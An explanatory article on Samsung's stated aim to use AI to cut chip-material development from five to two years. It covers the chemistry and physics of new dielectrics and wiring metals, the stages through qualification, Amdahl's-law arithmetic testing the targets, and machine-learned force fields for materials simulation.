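# Samsung's plan to shorten chip material development with AI

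## What Samsung announced and how a chip material is developed

Samsung Electronics, the South Korean chip and consumer electronics maker, aims to use artificial intelligence (AI) to shorten the development of a new chip material from five years to two and to find at least five times as many candidate materials worth testing. Choi Young-sang, a senior researcher at the company, presented these goals at an industry symposium in Seoul on 26 October 2026. The plan reportedly also aims to cut the number of experiments by over 80%, but this target is less well supported in press reports.

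Chip materials are the substances that stay in the finished chip, such as the insulator in a memory cell or the metal in the wiring, and those that the factory uses up in making it, such as the light-sensitive resist that transfers a circuit pattern onto the silicon. For decades manufacturers improved chips mainly by making the same parts smaller. Several of the substances in those parts now work badly at the sizes designers want. Replacing one takes years, because a film that performs well in a laboratory must also survive hundreds of other manufacturing steps and behave identically in billions of cells. AI can rank possible materials and choose which experiments to run. How much time this saves depends on how much of the five years is spent finding a material rather than making it work in a factory.

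### The announcement

The Korean business daily Edaily (이데일리), in *삼성 “AI로 반도체 신물질 개발 5년→2년 줄인다”* (2026), reported the cut from five years to two as a target. It said Choi spoke at the Automobile Hall in Seocho-dong, in southern Seoul, at an event held by KIAF, a forum of Korean industry associations. The Chinese financial portal Eastmoney (东方财富网), in *三星计划借助AI缩短芯片材料研发周期* (2026), republished another Chinese outlet's short Chinese version of a story by the South Korean news agency Yonhap. In that version, Choi says Samsung plans to use AI to shorten the development cycle from five years to two and to find more than five times as many promising candidates through screening.

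Eastmoney's version quotes Choi on the other two targets in a single sentence but does not include the 80% cut in experiments. That figure deserves more caution than the rest until a transcript or a fuller report confirms it.

Edaily calls Choi a "Master", while Eastmoney calls Choi the *fuzeren* ("person in charge") of SAIT, Samsung's long-term research institute, formerly the Samsung Advanced Institute of Technology. Choi is most likely a Master who works at SAIT rather than its head, and "person in charge" a loose translation, though only the Chinese version links Choi to SAIT. Samsung gives the rank of Master to technical specialists, and SEMICON Korea's *Youn Joung Cho*, a speaker's page for another Samsung materials researcher, translates it as "VP of Technology". SAIT has had a far more senior head than that. In February 2023 it was led by Kim Ki-nam, whose title was chairman, as Kim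 Pyeonghwa reported in *South Korea's Semiconductor Survival Means Technology*.

Edaily and Eastmoney also describe the occasion differently. Edaily calls it the "AI Safety and Governance Symposium", while Eastmoney describes a discussion of AI in industrial research and development. These are compatible, since one is the event's title and the other summarizes what people discussed, but a talk on materials research fits the summary much better than the title.

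In Eastmoney's version of the Yonhap story, Choi doesn't name an AI method, a material, a deadline or a risk. The missing deadline matters most for anyone who wants to check on the plan later, because without one, nobody outside the company can tell when Samsung has fallen behind. It is also unclear from the story where the five years begin and end.

Choi probably works at SAIT, which does research far ahead of production. In July 2020 Asia Economy's *'Smaller and Faster'... Samsung Electronics Accelerates Development of 'Future Semiconductors'* described the institute's research on graphene, a sheet of carbon one atom thick, for chip wiring, and on amorphous boron nitride, a compound of boron and nitrogen without a regular crystal structure. A separate group, the Material Development Team in Samsung's Semiconductor R&D Center, handles the materials that go into production. According to *Seongjun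 Park, PhD, Samsung Electronics* (2022), a biography from the chip industry's trade association, SEMI, that team develops resists, etching and cleaning chemicals, polishing chemicals, wafers, and precursors, the chemicals from which a factory deposits thin films. SukKoo Hong has led the team since December 2024 and is responsible for all of Samsung's semiconductor materials, according to SEMI's *Biography SMC Korea 2025* (2025). A target that comes from SAIT could therefore cover the whole path to production or only the part before the handover to Hong's team.

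The plan fits a wider push at Samsung to use AI in its chip business. In August 2026 the company hired two AI specialists as executives, one to lead AI models for chip research and the other to put its semiconductor data into a form that AI can use directly. According to Park Ji-eun (박, 2026), in *삼성전자, 반도체에 AI 더 입힌다…전문가 2명 임원 영입*, the hires are meant to shorten chip development and make production more efficient.

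### Why smaller chips need new materials

Three weeks before Choi's talk, another Samsung Master, Koo Bong-jin, explained why the company needs new materials. Koo gave a keynote to the Korean Ceramic Society in Seoul on 2 October 2026, on the theme that scaling, the industry's word for shrinking, again depends on materials. According to Hwang Se-woong's report, *삼성전자 "AI 반도체 미세화, 다시 소재로"⋯유전체·신소재 중요성 커져* (황, 2026), Koo said that every change in the structure of the transistor, the switch from which engineers build circuits, calls for new materials and new processes.

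DRAM (dynamic random-access memory), the working memory of computers, is the clearest of them. A DRAM cell stores a bit as electric charge on a capacitor, which consists of two electrodes with a dielectric between them. A dielectric is an electrical insulator: it keeps current from crossing while charge builds up on either side. The capacitance, or charge stored per volt, is

$$C = \varepsilon_0\, k\, \frac{A}{d}$$

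where $A$ is the area of the electrodes, $d$ the thickness of the dielectric, $\varepsilon_0$ a constant of nature, and $k$ the dielectric constant, the factor by which the material raises the capacitance above that of empty space. A smaller cell has less room for $A$. Manufacturers have compensated by building capacitors as tall, narrow columns, which have a lot of surface on a small footprint, and by thinning the dielectric. But once an insulator is only a few nanometres thick (a nanometre is a millionth of a millimetre), electrons begin to tunnel through it, and the cell loses its charge.

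That leaves $k$. A "high-k" dielectric 5 nanometres thick with $k = 40$ holds as much charge per unit of area as 0.49 nanometres of silicon dioxide, the industry's traditional insulator, for which $k = 3.9$. Silicon dioxide that thin would leak far too much to use. But materials with a high $k$ tend to have a small band gap, the energy an electron needs before it can carry current through the material, and a small gap means more leakage. Silicon dioxide has a gap of about 9 electronvolts. Hafnium oxide has a $k$ of roughly 20 and a gap of a little under 6, while one crystal form of titanium dioxide has a $k$ of around 100 and a gap of only about 3. So researchers are looking for a material whose $k$ and band gap are both high enough in a film a few nanometres thick. Koo said DRAM cells are close to their limits in how long they hold data and how reliably the chip can read the signal.

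Samsung is also developing a DRAM that arranges transistors and cells vertically, which saves chip area but creates new material problems. Koo gave the example of a stack of alternating silicon and silicon-germanium layers. The two materials have different atomic spacings, which strains the layers and can produce defects in the crystal. When the factory then deposits a dielectric film into the structure, the film may not fill it completely, leaving small voids.

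Similar problems arise in logic chips, which compute rather than store data. Their transistors were once flat, then shaped like upright fins. Now the gate, the electrode that switches the current, wraps all the way around the channel the current flows through. Each new shape changed what the insulator at the gate had to do and which materials could be used at the two ends of the channel, where current enters and leaves. A gate that wraps around a channel also needs a film of even thickness on surfaces that face sideways and downwards. For this reason, Koo stressed atomic layer deposition (ALD), which builds a film roughly one atomic layer at a time.

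Samsung's chief technology officer for chips, Song Jai-hyuk, said in October 2025 that the technology was moving from planar structures to vertical, bonded and stacked ones, according to Asia Economy's *Samsung CTO Song Jaehyuk*. Two days after Choi's announcement, Park Kwang-sun, head of the equipment maker Applied Materials' Korean arm, predicted that the shift from flat to three-dimensional designs would keep speeding up, as Jeon So-yeon (전, 2026) reported in *[테크서밋 2026]어플라이드 머티어리얼즈, “지속가능한 AI 시대 위해 3D 아키텍처 기술 필요”*. Park's company sells the machines for that shift and so has an interest in the forecast, but Samsung's own DRAM plans are consistent with it.

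Chips have long used copper, which conducts very well in bulk, for the wiring between transistors. According to Hwang, Koo told the ceramists that copper stops being the best choice once lines narrow to about 10 nanometres, and that Samsung is considering ruthenium and other metals in its place. Bulk ruthenium resists current more than four times as strongly as copper, but in very narrow lines copper resists more. An electron in copper travels about 40 nanometres on average before something scatters it, so in a 10-nanometre line it mostly hits the walls and the boundaries between crystal grains. In ruthenium that distance is under 10 nanometres, so narrowing the line raises its resistance less. Copper also needs a barrier layer to keep its atoms from drifting into the surrounding insulator. If the barrier takes 2 nanometres on each side, a 10-nanometre line has only 6 nanometres of copper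 left.

Koo said that even with a better metal, engineers would still have to pattern such fine lines accurately, join them to the copper wiring that remains elsewhere on the chip, and show that the connection lasts for years.

The insulator between a chip's wires should store little charge, unlike the one in a capacitor. Neighbouring wires act as an unwanted capacitor, which delays a signal by roughly the wire's resistance times the capacitance. A "low-k" dielectric lowers that capacitance, which reduces both the delay and the power wasted. Samsung uses a porous material made of silicon, oxygen and carbon. The pores help because empty space has the lowest possible $k$, 1, but they also weaken the material. Koo said that the lower the $k$, the more easily the film breaks, peels or suffers damage in later steps. Samsung therefore needs precursors that preserve the film's properties and gentler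 ways of using plasma, the energised gas that helps to deposit and etch films.

Koo's last example was the transistor channel. Samsung is looking at oxide channels for DRAM in case silicon ones cannot shrink much further. One candidate is IGZO, a compound of indium, gallium, zinc and oxygen that display makers already use in screens. A transistor with an IGZO channel leaks very little current when it is off, so a memory cell could keep its charge longer. The factory can also deposit IGZO at moderate temperatures, on top of circuits it has already built.

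### From an idea to volume production

This example shows which steps take up the years of development. Suppose a team wants a new dielectric for a DRAM capacitor, an oxide of three metals with a $k$ of 60. The numbers are illustrative, and real projects return to earlier steps far more often than this account suggests.

The work starts with a list of requirements. The film should be under 5 nanometres thick, leak less than a set amount at the operating voltage, and form at a temperature that does not ruin the transistors underneath. Chemists then look for compounds that might qualify, usually by varying ones they already know. Forty usable metals give 9,880 different sets of three, and varying the proportions of each set in steps of 10% raises the total above 355,000, which is more than any laboratory will make.

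Researchers shorten the list of possible materials by calculation, usually with density functional theory (DFT), a quantum-mechanical approximation for computing a material's properties from its atoms. DFT estimates a compound's dielectric constant, band gap and stability against decomposing into simpler oxides. Ranking many materials this way, so that chemists make and test only a few candidates, is called virtual screening. The calculation typically assumes a perfect, endlessly repeating crystal, whereas the real film will be perhaps a dozen atomic layers thick, with impurities, grain boundaries and an electrode on either side.

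If five compounds look good, the team next needs a way to put them on a wafer. For a thin film, that means finding a precursor for each metal, typically a molecule with a metal atom at its centre and organic groups around it. The precursor must evaporate easily but not decompose in the heated pipe. On the wafer, it must react quickly and cleanly, leaving no carbon in the film. A supplier must also be able to make it extremely pure. If no known molecule meets these conditions, chemists have to design and synthesise one. This step can delay a promising oxide for a long time, because computer predictions about the finished crystal give little information about whether anyone can deliver its ingredients as a vapour.

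The next step is deposition by ALD, which works in cycles. The machine lets precursor vapour into a chamber, where the molecules attach to the surface, and the reaction stops once no reactive sites are left. Inert gas then flushes out the surplus. Water vapour or ozone removes the organic groups and leaves a thin layer of oxide, and a second flush ends the cycle. Each cycle adds around 0.1 nanometres, so a 5-nanometre film takes about fifty cycles. Because the reaction limits itself, the film can be equally thick at the top and bottom of a deep, narrow hole, which few other methods achieve.

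For a film with three metals, the machine alternates cycles of three precursors, and the ratio between the cycles sets the film's composition. All three precursors have to work at the same temperature. If one of them starts to decompose at that temperature, its reaction no longer stops by itself, and the film loses its even thickness. Temperature, dose, flush time and the order of the cycles all affect the outcome, so even a single compound can require many trial runs.

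The team then uses X-rays to determine the material's composition and crystal structure, and optical instruments to measure its thickness. The results are often disappointing because the same chemical formula can yield different properties. Zirconium oxide has a $k$ of about 20 in one crystal form and close to 40 in another, and the form depends on the film's thickness, the heat treatment and the electrode below. If the imagined oxide reaches a $k$ of 60 only in a form that appears above 800 degrees Celsius, it fails, because that much heat would damage the rest of the chip. A compound that passes is a candidate confirmed in the laboratory, which is much stronger evidence than being selected by a computer.

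Engineers next build the film into a test device. At first this may be a flat capacitor, large enough to touch with a probe. They measure how much charge the film holds and how much leaks away as they raise the voltage. Later versions have the tall, narrow shape of a real DRAM capacitor. The electrodes matter as much as the dielectric, because a metal electrode may pull oxygen out of the oxide and leave gaps in the crystal through which current leaks. The team may therefore have to change the electrode too, or add a thin layer between it and the oxide.

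A good film can still fail at process integration, the work of making a new material function together with all the other steps of a chip's manufacture. Later steps heat the wafer again and may change the film's crystal structure. Etching gases may damage the film, and its metals may contaminate machines that other products share. In one well-known example, manufacturers routinely treat silicon transistors with hydrogen to repair defects, but hydrogen that enters an IGZO channel can make it conduct when it should be off. Engineers then have to shield the new material or change a step that already worked, which affects everything that depends on that step.

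A memory wafer takes about three months to go through the full manufacturing process, so a team that needs each result before planning the next test gets roughly four attempts a year. Engineers save time by running only the relevant part of the process on special wafers and by testing several variants in parallel, but some interactions appear only in the full process.

A material that survives all this faces qualification, the tests of reliability and yield that it must pass before volume production. Reliability concerns lifetime. Nobody can wait ten years to find out whether a chip lasts ten years, so engineers heat chips and raise the voltage to make them age faster. For failures that heat drives, the ratio between the lifetime in normal use and the lifetime under stress follows

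$$\frac{t_{\text{use}}}{t_{\text{stress}}} = \exp\!\left[\frac{E_a}{k_B}\left(\frac{1}{T_{\text{use}}}-\frac{1}{T_{\text{stress}}}\right)\right]$$

where $E_a$ is the energy barrier of the process that causes the failure, $k_B$ is Boltzmann's constant, which converts temperature into energy, and the temperatures $T$ count from absolute zero. With a barrier of 0.7 electronvolts, a chip at 125 degrees Celsius ages about 78 times as fast as one at 55 degrees. A thousand hours in the oven, roughly six weeks, then stand for almost nine years of use. Engineers could shorten the test with still harsher conditions, but extreme heat can cause failures that would never occur in a customer's machine. And if the recipe for the film changes after a failed test, the clock starts again.

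Yield is the share of chips that work. A 16-gigabit DRAM chip has about 17 billion cells, so if the new dielectric fails in one capacitor out of a billion, each chip has about 17 bad cells. Spare cells can replace a limited number of them. A laboratory that has measured a few hundred capacitors and found them all good cannot tell whether the failure rate is one in a billion or one in ten thousand. Only a long run on factory equipment can show the difference.

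Volume production adds demands that have little to do with physics. A supplier has to make the precursor in large quantities at constant purity, preferably with a second supplier as backup, and dozens of deposition machines have to produce the same film. If a metal is expensive or scarce, its price alone can end a project.

No public breakdown shows how Samsung's five years divide among these stages. AI is most obviously useful near the beginning, for ranking compounds and choosing deposition settings. A statistical model may also help plan integration tests or detect a bad trend early. It does not speed up a wafer's passage through the factory or shorten the thousand hours in the oven, but it may reduce how often a team has to repeat them.

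### Yearly products and five-year materials

The pressure on that timetable comes largely from high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of DRAM chips that sit beside AI processors and supply them with data. Samsung used to release a new generation about every two years but now plans one every year, in step with the AI processors of customers such as Nvidia, as Mujtaba reported in *Samsung Slashes Its HBM Development Cycle from 2 Years to 1*. That report is based on a Busan newspaper's account, which quoted an unnamed person familiar with the company, so the plan is not an official commitment. Samsung's public appearances are consistent with it, though. Nam (2026) reported in *Samsung showcases next-generation AI memory at OCP, highlights AMD partnership* that the company was already presenting HBM5 on 12 October 2026, the year in which Mujtaba had expected HBM4 to reach the market.

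Samsung's foundry business, which manufactures chips that other companies design, also uses speed to attract customers. In September 2026 it offered them a nine-month development period, the figure in the headline of Jeon Hwa-pyeong's article (전, 2026), *"개발기간 9개월로 단축"… 삼성 파운드리, 2나노·DTCO로 AI칩 승부수*. Such a period covers developing a product with materials and processes that largely exist already, and is too short for developing a new dielectric.

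Meanwhile, Song told an industry conference in February 2025 that technology development that used to take one year now takes two to three (The Korea Times, 2025). This was an executive's rough estimate for advanced chips in general, made while arguing for closer cooperation between companies. By that estimate, each technical step takes two or three times as long, while customers expect new products twice as often.

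When a new HBM generation came out every two years, a material that took five years to develop was ready two or three generations after the project began. With a new generation every year, it is ready five generations later. Cutting development to two years would bring the lag back down to two generations. This may be why a two-year target is attractive, though there is no report that Samsung derived it this way.

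The mismatch is less severe than comparing five years with one suggests. Many HBM generations differ in how the chips are stacked, connected and controlled, but can share a DRAM process and therefore most of its materials. A company can also stagger several material projects so that one finishes every year, even though each takes five. But it still has to guess which chip designs the materials will be used in. A team that starts a five-year project on a capacitor dielectric in late 2026 has to aim at the DRAM cell of 2031, without knowing whether that cell will stand upright or lie flat, or whether its channel will be silicon or an oxide. If the team guesses wrong, the film may meet every original requirement and still not be usable in any chip. A team that needs two years only has to predict the cell of 2028, whose design is likely to be mostly settled when the work begins.

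## What the three targets imply arithmetically

A team that starts work on a capacitor material in late 2026 will have it ready for the 2028 DRAM cell only if Samsung's two-year target covers everything up to volume production. Press reports of Choi's remarks don't make clear whether it does, what Samsung counts as a candidate or an experiment, or which projects the five-year figure comes from. Simple arithmetic still rules out some readings of the three targets and shows what the others would require.

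### What the targets leave undefined

The five years could begin when a team receives its list of requirements or when chemists make the first sample. They could end with a candidate confirmed in the laboratory, with SAIT's handover to the production materials team, or with the first chips for customers.

The overall speedup depends heavily on which stages the target covers. Suppose, for illustration, that a material spends five years at SAIT and another three in process integration and qualification. If the target covers only SAIT's part, cutting that part from five years to two makes it 2.5 times as fast, but the whole path shrinks from eight years to five, which is only 1.6 times as fast. If the five years already include integration and qualification, Samsung has to fit that work into the two years as well.

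The baseline is just as vague. Edaily calls it only the "existing" five years, which could be an average of Samsung's own projects or an industry rule of thumb. An average over materials that reached production would leave out the projects that failed, some of them after many years. If the five years describe a process that already includes virtual screening with DFT, AI has to improve on computer-assisted research. Otherwise, some of the promised gain may come from methods that are decades old.

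A "candidate" could be a compound that a computer has ranked highly or a film that has passed laboratory tests. In Eastmoney's version, Samsung selects promising candidates by screening, which fits a computer-ranked list better but doesn't rule out laboratory tests. The Chinese wording for the increase is also ambiguous. Strictly, a number that rises "by five times" becomes six times as large, but many writers use the phrase to mean five times as large. The calculations below assume the number becomes five times as large.

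An "experiment" could be one deposition run, one wafer or one measurement. If a wafer carries fifty small capacitors of different compositions, a laboratory can count it as one experiment or as fifty, and a change in counting method alone could produce an 80% cut. The calculations below assume that the unconfirmed 80% figure is accurate.

### How much of the five years AI has to affect

In 1967 the computer scientist Gene Amdahl put forward an argument about how much a computer gains from extra processors. The formula that engineers now call Amdahl's law applies to any process in which only one part gets faster:

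$$T_{\text{new}} = T\left[(1-p) + \frac{p}{s}\right]$$

Here $T$ is the old duration, $p$ is the share of it that the improvement affects, and $s$ is the factor by which that share speeds up. The remaining share, $1-p$, takes as long as before, so the total cannot fall below $T(1-p)$, however large $s$ is.

*Between Spark and Silicon* (2026), a paper on AI in hardware design, illustrates the formula by assuming that writing the design takes 20% of a project's time. AI that writes 20 times as fast would make the whole project only 1.235 times as fast, and even infinitely fast AI would make it only 1.25 times as fast. In a five-year materials project with the same proportions, the 20-fold speedup would cut one year of work to less than three weeks, but the project would still take slightly more than four years.

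Going from five years to two means removing 60% of the time, so $p(1-1/s)$ must equal 0.6, or

$$p = \frac{0.6}{1-1/s}$$

To cut development from five years to two, AI would have to speed up work that filled at least three years, or 60%, of the old schedule, even if it made that work instant. If AI sped up all the work equally, a factor of 2.5 would be enough.

The table gives the new length, in years, of a project that used to take five.

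| Share of time affected ($p$) | Twice as fast | 5 times as fast | 20 times as fast | Instant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 4.5 | 4.2 | 4.05 | 4.0 |
| 40% | 4.0 | 3.4 | 3.1 | 3.0 |
| 50% | 3.75 | 3.0 | 2.6 | 2.5 |
| 60% | 3.5 | 2.6 | 2.15 | 2.0 |
| 75% | 3.1 | 2.0 | 1.4 | 1.25 |
| 90% | 2.75 | 1.4 | 0.7 | 0.5 |

If the time spent on experiments falls in proportion to their number, an 80% cut makes experimental work five times as fast. The two-year target then requires experiments to account for 75% of the original five years. Three years and nine months of experiments would shrink to nine months, and the other fifteen months would stay the same. If experiments account for only half of the five years, the project would still take three years.

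The table also shows that once work is quick, making it much faster saves little more time. A Samsung researcher said in November 2026 that AI had cut one type of chip simulation from about a day to about a minute, as Park Ji-eun (박, 2026) reported in *삼성전자 "엔비디아 AI로 반도체 시뮬레이션 4000배 가속"*. If such simulations took up 5% of a five-year project, making them up to 4,000 times as fast would save three months.

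A faster search leaves a lot of other work in place. For instance, finding a substitute for copper sooner does not directly shorten the work on patterning, connections and reliability that Koo listed in Hwang's report. Human judgement may also be part of the fixed share. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026), which models AI-assisted work with the same formula, includes the novel part of a task in that share because it assumes that people have to think it through step by step and that extra AI agents don't help. The size of that part at Samsung depends on how many decisions its engineers are willing to leave to software.

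AI may also speed up several stages by different amounts. The new total is then the sum of each stage's old duration divided by its own speed-up. Suppose the five years consist of two years of search and laboratory tests, two of integration and one of qualification. If AI makes the first stage five times as fast and integration twice as fast but leaves qualification unchanged, the project takes 0.4 + 1 + 1 = 2.4 years. Samsung could cut this to two years by speeding up integration by a factor of 3.3 instead of 2. It could not get there by speeding up only the first stage further, because that stage would have to be instant. *Between Spark and Silicon* therefore presents its calculation as an argument against extrapolating from one fast step, not against large gains from AI overall.

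A stage can speed up even if none of its steps does, because it may need fewer of them. If a wafer takes three months to go through the factory, six full passes, run one after another, take eighteen months. If better predictions reduce the number of passes to three, integration takes nine months and $s$ is 2. But only eight such passes fit in two years, even if nothing else takes any time, and only five fit if a thousand-hour ageing test has to follow each pass before the next can start.

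Amdahl's formula assumes that stages follow one another, but *Between Spark and Silicon* concedes that real workflows are not serial. When stages overlap, speeding one up may not shorten the project. Suppose a team needs eighteen months to settle a film's composition while a supplier spends two years developing the precursors. Even if AI made the team's work instant, the project would still have to wait two years for the supplier, so $p$ should include only work that delays the project's completion. Overlap can also shorten a project without speeding up any task. A team can begin integration with its best candidate while still testing others, though it risks wasting wafers on the wrong material.

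*Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) suggests that AI may speed up different disciplines at different rates, depending on how well each can remove the bottlenecks in checking its ideas. It gives mathematics as an example of a field that may benefit early. Chip materials are much less favourable because engineers have to build and age a capacitor to learn whether it lasts. The paper adds that AI can reduce some of these bottlenecks itself, for example by searching health records for patients who could join a clinical trial. This lets the trial start sooner, although the treatment still takes as long as before. Samsung could save time in a similar way by reducing how long samples wait for a free machine or for someone to analyse the data.

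### Why fewer experiments need not mean less time

The assumption that 80% fewer experiments take 80% less time is also doubtful, because laboratories run experiments in batches. If a team needs two weeks to deposit a batch of films, measure them and decide what to try next, the total time depends on the number of batches.

| Experiments | Batch size | Rounds | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 50 | 20 | 40 weeks |
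| 200 | 50 | 4 | 8 weeks |
| 200 | 10 | 20 | 40 weeks |
| 200 | 1 | 200 | 400 weeks |

Cutting 1,000 experiments to 200 saves 32 weeks if the team runs batches of 50 in both cases. If it runs the 200 in batches of 10, they take as long as the original 1,000 did in batches of 50. Running the 200 one at a time takes more than seven years.

AI saves experiments largely by using earlier results to choose later ones. Bayesian optimization, a common method, chooses each next experiment with a statistical model that weighs predicted results against uncertainty. A team working in batches of 10 can use the first ten results to choose the next ten, while a team running a batch of 50 has to choose all 50 experiments before it sees any results. Smaller batches therefore tend to require fewer experiments but more rounds, so the batch size that saves the most experiments may not save the most time.

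A smaller batch may also take less time, depending on what fills the two weeks. If most of the time goes to fixed delays, such as preparing the machine or waiting for a microscope slot, ten samples take as long as fifty, and the 200 experiments take the full 40 weeks. If the machine handles samples one by one and there are no fixed delays, ten samples take 2.8 days and the twenty rounds take eight weeks.

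A mixture of the two is more realistic. With four days of fixed delay and a fifth of a day per sample, a batch of 50 still takes two weeks, but a batch of 10 takes six days. Twenty rounds then take 120 days, or about 17 weeks, which is 2.3 times as fast as the original 40 weeks, not five times. By Amdahl's formula, that speedup is too small to meet the two-year target even if experiments fill the entire five years.

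Robots can help with this. *What are the limits to biomedical research acceleration through general-purpose AI?* (2025) attributes the speed of robotic laboratories mainly to running many experiments in parallel and working without breaks, not to doing each task faster. Parallel work can save time even if the number of experiments doesn't fall. For example, 1,000 experiments in batches of 250 take four rounds, the same as 200 in batches of 50. But a robot cannot shorten a heat treatment that must last an hour. The paper makes the same point about cells, which grow at their own pace regardless of the equipment.

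The time saved also depends on which experiments are cut. A laboratory might spend 20% of its time on 900 quick tests of a film's composition and the other 80% on 100 slow tests of complete capacitors. Removing 800 of the quick tests would cut the number of experiments by 80% but the time by only about 18%. Even if the cut did little for the schedule, it could be well worth having, because Samsung would save wafers and precursors and could use the freed machines for other projects.

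### Five times the candidates with a fifth of the experiments

The targets for candidates and experiments are more demanding together than either is alone. Suppose a project used to run 1,000 experiments to get ten candidates, or 100 experiments per candidate. With five times the candidates and a fifth of the experiments, it would run 200 experiments to get fifty candidates, or four per candidate, which is 96% fewer. This comparison assumes that Samsung counts candidates and experiments at the same stage of development.

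A team can learn little about a new film from four experiments. Testing every combination of just two values each for temperature, dose, flush time and cycle order takes sixteen runs. For four to be enough, a model would have to predict good settings for a new compound from data on other compounds. Otherwise the team might reject good materials because it deposited them badly, or accept poor ones after a lucky run.

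The 96% reduction means much less if the fifty candidates are only computer predictions. The team might then test the best ten, with twenty experiments each, and leave the other forty untested. Experiments per tested candidate would fall by 80%, and the fivefold increase would be only in the number of predictions. A team can increase that number just by relaxing its criteria, for instance by lowering the minimum predicted dielectric constant from 60 to 50.

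A longer list of candidates is useful only if enough of them pass their laboratory tests. If three of the original ten passed and three of the new fifty do, Samsung has gained no confirmed candidates and has forty-seven failures to sort out instead of seven. Testing all fifty at twenty experiments each would also take 1,000 experiments, which cancels the saving. *What are the limits to biomedical research acceleration through general-purpose AI?* similarly argues that, for drugs and proteins, the gain from computer-aided discovery can be judged only after counting the effort of validating what the AI proposes.

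More candidates also compete with a shorter schedule. If AI makes each candidate five times as quick to find and test, a team can handle the old number in a fifth of the time or five times as many in the old time, but not both. Doing more in the same time is the alternative that the computer scientist John Gustafson set against Amdahl's law in 1988, and *The Novelty Bottleneck* applies it to AI agents. Samsung wants more candidates and less time at once. If the number of candidates rises by a factor $w$, the formula becomes

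$$T_{\text{new}} = T\left[(1-p) + \frac{p\,w}{s}\right]$$

where $s$ is now the speed-up per candidate. With $w = 5$ and $s = 5$, the project takes as long as before. To bring it down to two years when the affected work fills 75% of the schedule, $s$ has to be 25. That matches the other two targets, because four experiments instead of 100 is also a factor of 25. So all three targets can hold at once for candidates confirmed in the laboratory if the time per candidate falls as steeply as the experiments do, and if this work used to take up three-quarters of the five years. For candidates that exist only on a computer, a factor of 25 is far easier to reach, since Samsung can run more calculations in parallel, but a longer list of predictions doesn't by itself bring any material closer to production.

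More confirmed candidates would still be valuable, because most of the risk comes later. If each has a 5% chance of surviving integration and qualification, independently of the others, ten candidates give a 40% chance that at least one succeeds, and fifty give 92%. A project with fifty would be much less likely to have to start over, which could save years. The gain would be smaller in practice, because fifty variations on one compound may all fail for the same reason, such as a metal that contaminates the factory's machines. Samsung would also need enough wafers and engineers to take many candidates through integration at the same time.

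## Computer studies that predict new materials

The cheapest way for Samsung to find more candidate materials is by computer. SAIT says on its website that it has models for predicting the performance of new channel materials, wiring metals and dielectrics, but it gives no figures for their accuracy. Published research, some of it by SAIT's own scientists, is therefore the best guide to what such models can do. Some of these studies rank hundreds of thousands of possible materials. Researchers made some of the selected materials in a laboratory in only three of the studies below, for a total of eight materials.

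### From electrons to forces

Most computer searches for materials use density functional theory (DFT). In principle, researchers could calculate every property of a material from one quantum mechanical equation for its electrons, but no computer can solve it exactly for more than a few atoms, because each electron's motion depends on all the others. DFT instead uses the electron density, which is the average number of electrons per unit volume at each point in space. In 1964 the physicists Pierre Hohenberg and Walter Kohn proved that this density alone determines a material's lowest possible energy. Nobody knows the exact formula for one part of that energy, so researchers approximate it, which causes most of DFT's errors.

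A calculation starts with a small box of atoms that repeats endlessly in all directions. The program finds the electron density with the lowest energy, works out the force on each atom, moves the atoms a little in the direction of the forces, and repeats these steps until the forces almost vanish. Researchers call this relaxing the structure. They can then compute the material's band gap and dielectric constant.

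The dielectric constant has an electronic part, which comes from electrons shifting in an electric field, and an ionic part, which comes from charged atoms shifting. The ionic part takes much longer to compute because it depends on how the whole crystal vibrates. Gu, Le and colleagues (2026) report in *AI-driven Inverse Design of Complex Oxide Thin Films for Semiconductor Devices* that one public database has the electronic part for over 34,000 structures but the full constant for only about 5,000. They add that DFT often puts the band gaps of good insulators 1 to 2 electronvolts too low. That error is large when a capacitor needs a gap of 5 or 6 electronvolts, but it matters less for ranking similar materials because the errors are mostly in the same direction.

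DFT is also slow. The time for a standard calculation grows roughly with the cube of the number of electrons, so ten times as many atoms take about a thousand times as long. A machine-learned potential, also known as a machine-learned force field, avoids most of this cost. It treats the energy of a structure as a sum of contributions from its atoms:

$$E = \sum_i \varepsilon_i, \qquad \mathbf{F}_i = -\frac{\partial E}{\partial \mathbf{r}_i}$$

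Here $\varepsilon_i$ is the contribution of atom $i$, which a neural network computes from the types and positions of nearby atoms, often those within 0.6 nanometres. The force $\mathbf{F}_i$ on the atom is the negative gradient of the energy with respect to its position $\mathbf{r}_i$, because atoms move towards lower energy. Researchers train the network on structures with known DFT results, adjusting it until its energies and forces are close to the DFT values. The forces supply most of the information, because a box of 96 atoms has only one energy but 288 force components, three for each atom.

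Each contribution depends only on nearby atoms, so computing time grows in proportion to the number of atoms, which makes simulations of thousands of atoms practical. But the potential reproduces the errors in the DFT data. It also does not model electrons, so it cannot predict a band gap or how much current leaks through a film. For those properties, researchers use DFT itself or a separate network that estimates them directly from the structure.

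### SAIT's test of machine-learned potentials

SAIT tested how well such potentials work for two materials that chipmakers already use: silicon nitride, which stores charge in flash memory, and hafnium oxide, the high-k dielectric. In *Benchmark of Machine Learning Force Fields for Semiconductor Simulations* (2023), Kim, Na and colleagues used about 2,600 GPU-days for DFT simulations, or roughly seven years on a single graphics processor. They simulated melting hafnium oxide at up to 5,000 kelvin and cooling it again, in boxes of 32 hafnium and 64 oxygen atoms, to produce many disordered arrangements.

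They then trained ten models on the data. They compared the energies and forces the models predicted with DFT, and also checked how the models performed in use, for example whether simulations kept realistic distances between atoms and whether the models gave the right volume and stiffness for a crystal.

Models with small errors in energies and forces sometimes failed these practical checks. DimeNet++ had the smallest errors overall, but it predicted volumes poorly for unfamiliar hafnium oxide structures. GemNet-dT predicts forces directly, which made it 2.2 times as fast as a related model that derives them from the energy gradient. However, its simulations don't conserve energy, and it did much worse on volume and stiffness.

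Simulations of hafnium oxide with a third model, Allegro, failed completely. Two hafnium atoms that had come too close attracted each other when they should have repelled. Kim and colleagues traced this to the training data, which contained no structures made of hafnium alone and so had few examples of hafnium atoms very close together. The silicon nitride data did include pure silicon and pure nitrogen, and Allegro simulated that material without trouble. Its lead developer later supplied settings that gave lower errors, so the model may perform better than SAIT's results suggest.

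Such failures matter in a search for new materials because existing data covers those materials poorly. At SAIT's 2023 rate, generating new DFT data for every compound would also take far too much computing. Researchers have since reduced this problem with universal potentials, which they train once on compounds from across the periodic table. *CHIPS-FF* (2024) introduced a public benchmark of these potentials for semiconductor materials.

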